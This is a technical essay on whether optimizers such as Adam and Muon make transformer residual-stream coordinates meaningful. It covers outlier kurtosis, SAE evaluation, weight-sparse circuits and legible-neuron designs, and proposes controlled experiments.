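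The gating factors and biases that DeepSeek-V4 trains with AdamW shouldn't favour any coordinate. DeepSeek-V4 keeps several parallel copies of the residual stream, and these parameters help control how the copies mix. If the rows of X are the copies, B is the mixing matrix and R is a rotation, then (B X) R = B (X R), so rotating every copy in the same way gives the same result before or after mixing.

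*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) switches the embeddings and unembedding to momentum with "Sinkhorn balancing" but keeps AdamW for the gains. Sinkhorn methods alternately rescale the rows and columns of a matrix. In an embedding table, one set corresponds to tokens and the other to residual coordinates, so the balancing probably still depends on the native axes. Dividing each token's gradient by its length, without also rescaling the coordinates, would avoid this because a rotation doesn't change lengths.

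Some variants of Muon also make training depend on the residual axes again. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions one that normalizes each row of the update and another that rescales individual weights. Normalizing rows creates this dependence in matrices that write to the stream, where each row belongs to a residual coordinate, but not in matrices that read from it, where each row belongs to an MLP neuron or an attention head.

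### How much of the alignment disappears?

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They combined Muon with a single normalization gain for all coordinates and an extra learned matrix after the embedding table and before the unembedding. The table shows results for models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

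| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon, including the embeddings | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and only one of the other changes | 66.69 or 703.23 | 11.2 or 12.3 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and both other changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Muon alone, used in the standard way, lowered the excess kurtosis by only 13%. Using it for the embeddings as well lowered it by 80%, to 361, which is still extremely high. Kaul and colleagues had seen something similar with OrthoAdam when each coordinate had its own gain.

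The extra matrix, P, solves the embedding problem while still letting Adam train the embeddings. P starts as an orthogonal matrix and multiplies each token's embedding before it enters the stream. Adam's step sizes follow the axes of the embedding table, which no longer have to match the axes of the stream. Rotating the stream by R changes P to RP, and Muon's updates to P rotate in the same way. Multiplying P into the table after training gives the finished model a standard architecture.

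With all three changes, no part of training should favour the native axes, so by symmetry the excess kurtosis should be about 0. Park and colleagues found 0.04. They also trained a model with all three changes on a trillion tokens, and its kurtosis never rose sharply.

It is hard to say how much of the reduction is due to Muon, because the effect of each change depends on the others and the comparison lacks a model trained with Adam and both of the other changes. A single gain isn't enough to prevent heavy tails, since the Adam models of Kaul and colleagues had a single gain and still developed them. So Muon was probably necessary for the reduction, but clearly not sufficient.

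The published recipes for Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 resemble the second row of the table more than the last one. Much larger models could behave differently, but we shouldn't assume that these three have no outlier dimensions just because most of their weights were trained with Muon.

Surprisingly, the outlier-free model used ordinary softmax, which had kept kurtosis high in Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam models. Softmax evidently doesn't always have that effect, although the optimizers and model sizes were different, and the measurements may have been too.

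SOAP, the optimizer that He and colleagues tested, instead runs Adam in axes calculated from past gradients. If we rotate a gradient matrix G to R G, then G Gᵀ becomes R (G Gᵀ) Rᵀ, and its eigenvectors rotate too. The rotated gradient has the same coordinates along the rotated eigenvectors as the original gradient had along the original ones, so Adam takes the same step in those axes. The order and signs of the eigenvectors are arbitrary, but reordering axes and flipping their signs are the only changes of axes that make no difference to Adam. SOAP is therefore rotation-equivariant in principle.

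SOAP greatly reduced outliers in a standard 125-million-parameter model, but less so in a version with gated attention, an architecture meant to prevent outliers. In the gated model, kurtosis, on a measure with a minimum of 1, fell from 28.8 to 16.7. Keeping AdamW and raising ε, which makes its step sizes less adaptive, lowered kurtosis slightly more, to 16.0. The gated model may have had another source of alignment, such as separate gains.

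Switching optimizers after pretraining probably won't help much. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with Adam and Muon on eight tasks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four tasks, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. Caples, who ran the TinyStories comparison of Adam and gradient descent, guesses that alignment would survive a switch from Adam to gradient descent, because gradient descent pushes features neither toward the axes nor away from them. The same reasoning applies to Muon, and the fine-tuning results roughly fit it.

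### A large direction can remain

The best reason to expect easier interpretation is that very large coordinates distort many standard measurements. Suppose two unrelated vectors both have the value 50 in the same coordinate, and their other 4,095 coordinates vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Their cosine similarity is about 0.38, but it would be about 0 without the large coordinate.

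Very large activations can also make SAE scores misleading. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with activations this large, one or two directions could account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the affected layers. An SAE that reconstructed only those directions would have a high explained variance but miss almost everything else. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a blog post, reports that growing activation variance can inflate the scores of SAEs on larger models even as their reconstructions preserve the models' behaviour less well.

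But these distortions depend on how large the activations are along a direction, not on whether that direction is a coordinate axis. If we rotate the two vectors in the example together, their cosine similarity is still 0.38. An optimizer that merely turned the large direction away from the axes would lower the kurtosis without removing the distortions.

An identity from He and colleagues makes the distinction precise. Let X hold the activations of n tokens, with one row per token and one column for each of the d coordinates, and scale it so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

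n²d · kurtosis + Σ_{i≠j} (XᵀX)ᵢⱼ² = Σ_{a,b} (XXᵀ)ₐᵦ².

Kurtosis here means the paper's version, which compares the average sizes of the coordinates. The second term measures how much different coordinates vary together (without subtracting their means), and the right side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are. A rotation doesn't change the right side, so it can lower the kurtosis only by increasing the second term.

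As an extreme case, suppose every token has the same vector in a stream with 768 coordinates. The kurtosis is 768 if the vector lies along one axis and 1 if its entries are all equal, but the tokens are impossible to tell apart in both cases.

So we can't tell from a kurtosis near the Gaussian value whether a model still has a dominant direction. Park and colleagues also report that their Adam model had massive activations at punctuation and similar tokens, while the model with all three changes had no activation more than six standard deviations from the mean. If the standard deviation was computed over all tokens, the second model is unlikely to have a few very large token vectors, but this measurement would miss a large direction that every token shares.

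Researchers could settle this by measuring the share of variance along the top few directions before and after subtracting the mean. If the shares are much lower in the outlier-free model, its SAEs and similarity measures should be easier to trust. But they can already get much of this benefit with Adam models by leaving out the first token, subtracting the mean and rescaling large directions.

### What would an analyst gain or lose?

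Researchers would at least not be tempted to label the coordinates of a model without a preferred basis. They would know from how it was trained that its axes are arbitrary, without needing a rotation control. The model would also be a useful control for methods that read coordinates in other models. For example, researchers could apply Nalagatla's sign patterns to the model that Park and colleagues released. If the patterns detected animals and professions as well there as in ordinary models, their success wouldn't depend on basis alignment.

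However, models trained without a preferred basis should lose the advantage that de Varda and colleagues found for native coordinates, along with the tendency of linear readouts to rely on fewer of them. Researchers would then need a probe, an SAE or some other fitted method for every feature. The loss would be modest because the advantage was small. One least-squares fit is enough to find even the frequency direction, which lies close to a few coordinates in some models.

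The loss could be more serious if aligning features with the axes also affects the angles between them. Features on different axes are at right angles, so alignment may reduce interference, as de Varda and colleagues suggested but did not test. Muon could also place features at right angles without aligning them with the axes. If it placed features at right angles less often, they would be harder to separate with any method.

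Methods that work with directions, such as steering vectors and ordinary linear probes, would work just as well on models without a preferred basis, because they give the same results when we rotate them along with the model. This is also true of probes with an L2 penalty, which depends only on the length of the weight vector. Probes with an L1 penalty would give different results after a rotation, because the penalty favours weight vectors whose coordinates are mostly zero.

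SAE training isn't completely independent of the choice of basis. The reconstruction error doesn't depend on the axes, but researchers usually train SAEs with Adam or AdamW, whose updates do. A very large activation along one coordinate might therefore affect training differently from an equally large activation along a direction between the axes. One could test this by training SAEs on the original and rotated activations of the same model.

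MLP neurons would have a preferred basis under any optimizer because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. But Adam adapts the step size for each of a neuron's weights, and Muon doesn't. Neurons in Muon models could therefore be more or less interpretable than those in Adam models for reasons unrelated to the residual stream.

### More changes than the axes

If a Muon model were easier to interpret, its lack of preferred axes might not be the reason. The quantization results of Park and colleagues suggest that the models also differ in other ways. QuaRot's rotations should remove most of the harm that basis alignment does to quantization, but after rotation the Adam model still had a perplexity of 16.6 at four-bit precision, compared with 14.4 for the outlier-free model.

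Singh tested how well nine optimizers recover a known 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from a limited number of measurements. Many other matrices fit the same measurements, so the result depends on which solution an optimizer tends to find. At their best learning rates, the four rotation-equivariant optimizers (gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and a version of Adam with one shared divisor) all came closer to the true matrix than Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor. The worst run in the equivariant group had an error of 0.313, compared with 0.337 for the best run in the other group.

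But equivariance didn't fully determine the result. Another equivariant optimizer that Singh designed had an error of 0.61, while Adam's was between 0.56 and 0.58. Signum, which isn't equivariant, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate fell slowly enough.

Singh explains part of this with a theorem. If an update depends only on the current gradient G and commutes with rotations of its columns, it must have the form

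H(G Gᵀ) G,

where H is some matrix that depends on G Gᵀ. Rotating the columns turns G into G Q and leaves G Gᵀ unchanged, because Q Qᵀ = I. The theorem allows many choices of H. Gradient descent uses a constant, so directions with large singular values get larger steps, while Muon effectively uses (G Gᵀ)^(−1/2), which gives them all equal steps. Both ignore the axes, but they can learn very different things.

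In practice, Muon's updates differ greatly from those of gradient descent. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, Magakyan and colleagues found that one singular value of the momentum was often at least ten times larger than the rest. Gradient descent would move the weights mostly along the direction corresponding to that value, while Muon moves them equally along all the directions its approximation can handle.

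Muon seems to spread information more evenly than Adam. In a 160-million-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found that Muon's weight matrices had flatter singular value spectra than Adam's across ten random seeds. Models trained with Muon also learned rare facts better. Ruan and colleagues similarly found that Muon spread the variance of hidden states over more directions in language and image models. The features these models learned were also more robust to corrupted inputs and more useful for new tasks.

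Spreading information more evenly could make a model easier or harder to interpret. Rare features might become easier to detect if they are no longer so much weaker than common ones. But an SAE limited to a fixed number of features per token might explain less of the activity if the activity spans more dimensions.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) give a reason for concern in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They trained a small linear network on one task with seven input formats and seven output formats, but showed it only some of the pairings. The network learned a shared representation and handled the unseen pairings when trained with stochastic gradient descent, but memorized the training pairings when trained with a simplified version of Muon. They attribute the difference to Muon learning all features at once, while gradient descent learns the strongest ones first.

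A network that learns the same operation separately for each pairing has more mechanisms to explain. However, Dragutinović and colleagues mainly compare Muon with gradient descent, and Adam, like Muon, seems to lack gradient descent's preference for simple solutions. So their results don't imply that replacing Adam with Muon would make a language model less orderly.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have compared SAEs or individual neurons in matched Adam and Muon language models. Ruan and colleagues used the same training budget for both optimizers, but measured robustness, transfer and the spread of variance rather than whether the features were interpretable.

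The closest study, *Weight Decay Shapes Representation Geometry*, varied other training choices. It trained 64 small image transformers on traffic signs and found that weight decay had the strongest influence on how SAEs behaved, with a sharp change near 0.01. Weight decay could easily confound a comparison of optimizers, because the best value for Adam may not be the best for Muon.

Comparing models with the same loss won't reliably reveal this problem. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) trained small GPT-2 models using Muon with weight decay ranging from 0.00001 to 0.1, and the validation loss only changed from 3.992 to 3.980. If language models have a similar threshold, two of them could have almost the same loss but very different SAEs. A fair comparison would tune each optimizer separately and repeat the SAE measurements at several weight decay values.

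Models trained with different optimizers still need to be matched on loss. After 10,000 steps in Wang and colleagues' experiment, validation loss was 3.565 with Muon and 3.924 with Adam. Comparing those two models would confuse the effect of the optimizer with the effect of having learned more. Checkpoints should be saved often so that the models can be compared at the same loss, and then again after the same number of tokens.

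The experiment also needs a way to separate the axes from Muon's other effects. Three ways of training would be enough:

| Optimizer | Do layers share preferred axes? | Separate step sizes? |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | Yes | Yes |
| Adam, with a different random rotation for each matrix | No | Yes |
| Muon | No | No |

The middle group would use a variant of OrthoAdam that rotates only the residual-stream dimension of each matrix, so MLP neurons would be treated as usual. Giving every layer the same rotation would only relabel the stream, as in the "shared rotation" model of Elhage and colleagues. All three groups should have a single normalization gain and the extra embedding matrix that Park and colleagues used. In the middle group, the rotations should also cover the residual-stream dimension of that extra matrix.

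Models with 100 to 400 million parameters would be large enough for a first test. Each group would need at least five seeds because the native advantage is small. The matching test with rotated axes would first confirm that the advantage disappears in the second and third groups.

Each model's SAE scores should be compared with a baseline from the same model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests three baselines, which freeze the SAE's reading weights at random values, freeze its writing directions, or keep those directions close to where they started. Such baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 at detecting known concepts with a few features, compared with 0.72, and 0.73 at making targeted edits, compared with 0.72. On the first two measures, a difference of 0.03 between an Adam model and a Muon model would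 be as large as the benefit of fully training the SAE.

Researchers should compare how far the trained SAEs exceed the baselines in each model, because random SAEs might also do better on one kind of model than on another. They should also measure how much the model's loss rises when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations, which would be more informative than explained variance. In a synthetic test with 3,200 known features, three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. For the same reason, the comparison should include at least one task where researchers know which variables a successful model has to track.

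If SAEs do equally well on both groups of Adam models, shared axes don't affect methods that find directions. If SAEs do worse on the group with separate rotations, shared axes probably help keep features apart. Any further difference between that group and the Muon models would come from how the optimizers distribute their steps. This further difference seems likely to be the largest, because alignment has had such small effects on ordinary coordinates.

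## Can coordinates be made meaningful on purpose?

Adam favours the native axes only because it gives each weight its own step size, which doesn't directly reward a model for putting one clear signal on one coordinate. Researchers have trained models using methods meant to make individual units interpretable, but not all of these methods affect the residual coordinates. The most successful method so far forces almost all the weights to be zero.

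### Why a limit on connections favours the axes

In the two-dimensional French example, rotating the model changed the MLP neuron's reading weights from (3, 0) to (2.12, 2.12). Weight decay penalises both versions equally, because the squared weights add up to 9 in each. But the rotation raised the number of nonzero weights from one to two and the sum of their absolute values from 3 to 4.24, so a penalty on either quantity favours the original axes.

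The difference grows with the stream's width. If a neuron reads one of 2,048 coordinates, a random rotation gives it 2,048 nonzero weights and raises the sum of their absolute values about 36-fold. Keeping only the two largest weights would preserve about 1% of the weight vector's squared length. A model with few connections per neuron therefore can't use a rotated copy of its solution, but it can still reorder the coordinates or flip their signs. Like Adam, a limit on connections thus favours the axes as a set but no particular coordinate.

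The limit also favors giving a feature its own axis. Suppose ten neurons depend on whether the text is inside a list. They need ten connections in total if one coordinate carries this information, but 1,000 to read all of it if it is spread evenly over 100 coordinates. Using one coordinate therefore leaves 990 connections for other uses. Adam's step sizes don't have this effect, because a neuron can have 2,048 small weights without reducing the number of connections available elsewhere.

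Two features can still share a coordinate under this limit, but telling them apart would take extra connections, so sharing should be less efficient than in an ordinary dense model.

### Training and pruning a sparse model

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models on Python code. Most had eight layers and 2,048 residual coordinates. After every AdamW step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They began with dense matrices and kept fewer weights over the first half of training, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight still receives updates, so it can return if an update makes it large enough to be kept.

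They chose RMSNorm over LayerNorm because subtracting the mean would make zeros in the stream nonzero. They also zeroed all but the largest quarter of the values that each layer reads from or writes to the stream. This zeroing would break the rotation symmetry even with dense weights, because rotating the stream changes which values are largest. But sparser weights gave simpler circuits with the other settings unchanged, so weight sparsity has its own effect.

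A circuit here means the small part of a model that performs one task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the fewest parts that could reach a loss of 0.15. A part could be an MLP neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a single coordinate at a point where a layer reads or writes it.

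The search learns one number per part. If the number is positive, the search keeps the part; otherwise it replaces the part's value with its average over the training text. This on/off choice has no useful gradient, so the search uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. It minimizes the task loss plus a penalty for every part kept. The size of the circuit is the number of nonzero weights connecting the remaining parts.

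### A circuit that counts brackets

One task is to decide whether a Python list should end with "]" or, if it is nested inside another list, with "]]". Gao and colleagues traced the computation through five residual coordinates:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket writes to coordinates 759, 826 and 1711.
2. An attention head in layer 2 combines these three values into one and averages it over the preceding text. It writes the average to coordinate 1249, which therefore measures how deeply the list is nested.
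3. A head in layer 4 uses coordinate 1249 to decide how strongly to attend. Only in nested lists is the value large enough to overcome the head's attention sink. The head then writes to coordinate 1079, which favours "]]".

This description predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a short flat one, because two opening brackets in 40 tokens give the same average as one in 20. The full model does make this error, and its failures closely follow the value of coordinate 1249. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment cause the opposite error, making a flat list look nested. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists, so the weakness isn't specific to sparse models.

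Predicting behaviour on new inputs is much better evidence for a label than a list of top-activating examples. But the circuit is simpler than the model, because the researchers removed layer 3's contribution to coordinate 1249 by hand and enlarged layer 2's to compensate. They checked that layer 3 mostly repeats layer 2. Replacing layer 3's output with a rescaled copy of layer 2's raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 for deleting it.

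The label also applies only to this task. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so they could do other things on other text. The quotation-mark circuit is more self-contained, using 9 of the 41 connections its main components have. There, layer 10 writes positive values to coordinate 83 inside double-quoted strings, negative values inside single-quoted ones and values near zero elsewhere, even across the whole training distribution. The researchers chose this example because it was unusually clean.

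### The gain and the price

On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Deleting a circuit from the full sparse model badly damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The 16-fold difference is good evidence that sparse training puts computations on the axes, but weaker evidence that it simplifies them. The search removes neurons and coordinates, not directions. A dense model could do the same computation along a few directions that aren't axes, and its circuit would still look large.

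In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single MLP weights, each of which connects one residual coordinate to one neuron. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. To check the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. For a good rule, the first recovers at least 75% of the lost performance and the second at most 25%. The rule also can't apply to more than half of all tokens. The table shows how many nonzero weights had a rule that held up reliably on new text.

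| Model | Training text | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | Varied text | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Individual weights in dense models usually have smaller effects, which are harder to measure, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ordering among weights with effects of similar size. At least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short rule.

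Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. For a given total number of weights, making the model sparser also worsens its loss. Widening the residual stream while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both the loss and the circuits, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. In harder tasks, some concepts are still spread across several parts of the model that also serve other functions.

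A sparse model might instead help explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained the two together, with learned maps between their streams at each layer. They changed the value of a sparse-model coordinate that distinguished single from double quotation marks, then mapped the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. The mapped edit moves the dense model's stream along a direction that needn't be an axis, so this method doesn't require the dense model's own coordinates to be meaningful.

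### Readable neurons, arbitrary coordinates

Other designs aim at MLP neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The SoLU activation function multiplies each activation by its softmax value. This turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (2, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) into four values of 0.25, but hardly changes (4, 0, 0, 0). A feature spread over many neurons therefore shrinks, while a feature on one neuron keeps most of its strength.

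In models with up to 40 layers, people who didn't know which model a neuron came from found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons with SoLU and 35% without it. With 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after it restored performance, but apparently by enlarging features spread across many neurons, which SoLU had shrunk. One neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right" had many more weak responses to unrelated text after the LayerNorm.

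SoLU probably made some features easier to see and hid others. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure because it considered only strong activations. The pruning test for sparse models is less vulnerable to this problem because it replaces everything outside a circuit with averages, which would also remove any hidden features there that the task needs.

Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built a 125-million-parameter model from units with values between 0 and 1. Each MLP unit combines two such values, A and B, as A·B ("A and B") or A·(1 − B) ("A and not B"). Attention values have the same form. A penalty on v(1 − v) pushes each value v towards 0 or 1, but its average equals

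μ(1 − μ) − variance,

where μ is the mean of v. This is zero for a unit that switches between 0 and 1, but also for one that is always 1. With the penalty alone, only 2% of MLP values were both decisive and responsive to the input. Adding a penalty for low variance, and letting each unit mix in some of the usual activation function, raised this to 78%, with 50% for attention values. The model performed about as well as an ordinary one.

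A unit can be decisive without having a meaning people would recognize. Only 39% of the MLP units had outputs that decoded directly to a recognizable category of words. The figure rose to 65% when Oskin also allowed a learned change of axes at each layer.

This design restricts what a unit detects but not the direction in which it writes. SoLU likewise acts only inside the MLP layer. In both cases, the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream can compensate for a rotation of the stream, so neither design gives the residual axes a special role.

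A training penalty can reduce the number of units that read each feature without involving the coordinate axes. In a single training run, Oskin penalized correlations between units, which cut the average number of units reading a concept from 21 to 1.4 without hurting performance. These concepts are directions in the stream, and the penalty is the same however the stream is rotated. The limit on weights, by contrast, depends on the axes because it counts connections to individual coordinates.

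### Choosing the axes in advance

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin trained a 12-layer model with a fixed rotation inserted halfway through. An added loss term kept the first half of the layers at right angles to the final prediction and turned the second half towards it.

| Training method | Runs that produced a usable model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 |
| Added loss term only | 2 of 8 |
| Loss term and a dense random rotation | 7 of 8 |
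| Loss term and a signed permutation | 9 of 9 |

The differences in reliability are uncertain because there were so few runs and the ordinary recipe failed almost half the time. It is clearer that the choice of rotation hardly affected quality, since models from 25 runs with 13 different rotations performed about as well as successful ordinary ones. Training was also smoother with signed permutations than with dense rotations, possibly because per-coordinate normalization gains can be matched to coordinates that have been reordered but not to coordinates that have been mixed together.

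Oskin then drew a random set of axes before training and penalized correlations between them in the first half of the model. Seven of eight runs succeeded, and squared correlations were 3 to 28 times lower along the chosen axes than along other random ones. Perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5. So a model can be trained to organize its activity around axes chosen in advance.

But uncorrelated axes aren't necessarily meaningful. Principal components are uncorrelated by construction, and Cunningham and colleagues found that in early layers they were much less interpretable than SAE features. Oskin suggests that models trained with the same chosen axes would be directly comparable. The models might share the same set of axes, but the penalty doesn't determine which concept each axis represents, so one would still have to match axes between models. Choosing axes for their meaning would require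 something besides the penalty, such as a limit on connections or a set of labelled concepts.

### Does the optimizer still matter?

Gao and colleagues trained all their sparse models with AdamW, but the coordinates would have a special role under any optimizer. Their method keeps only the largest entries of a matrix, and which entries are largest depends on the axes. A rotation-equivariant optimizer, such as gradient descent or Muon, would therefore remove only one source of alignment.

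Adam's contribution may also have been smaller than usual. Gao and colleagues set ε, the constant added to Adam's divisor, to 0.1 instead of a tiny number. If the weights' typical gradients are much smaller than 0.1, the divisor is nearly the same for every weight and the update resembles gradient descent with momentum. Kurtosis in the residual stream still rose as the weights became sparser, which suggests that the limit on connections also produces heavy tails.

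The optimizer could still affect how well sparse training works, because it influences which weights grow large enough to be kept. When Gao and colleagues tried to save memory by keeping Adam's running averages for only the most important weights, training got noticeably worse. They mention gradient descent as an alternative. Muon might fit less well, because it changes a matrix along many directions and the sparsity limit would then discard most of each change.

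By contrast, any special role for residual coordinates in the two designs for readable neurons would have to come from the optimizer or the normalization gains, as in ordinary models. Oskin's chosen axes fall in between. AdamW worked along the native axes throughout, but the model still adopted different ones when the loss rewarded them.

One could separate the effect of the optimizer from that of limiting connections by training sparse and dense models with both AdamW and Muon, using a single normalization gain and the extra embedding matrix of Park and colleagues. The sparse and dense models should have the same activation limits, or none. The rotation test of de Varda and colleagues could then measure how much content lies on the native axes. If the limit on connections is responsible, both sparse models should show a large advantage for native axes. If only the sparse model trained with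 AdamW shows this advantage, sparse training would depend on Adam's preference for the axes.
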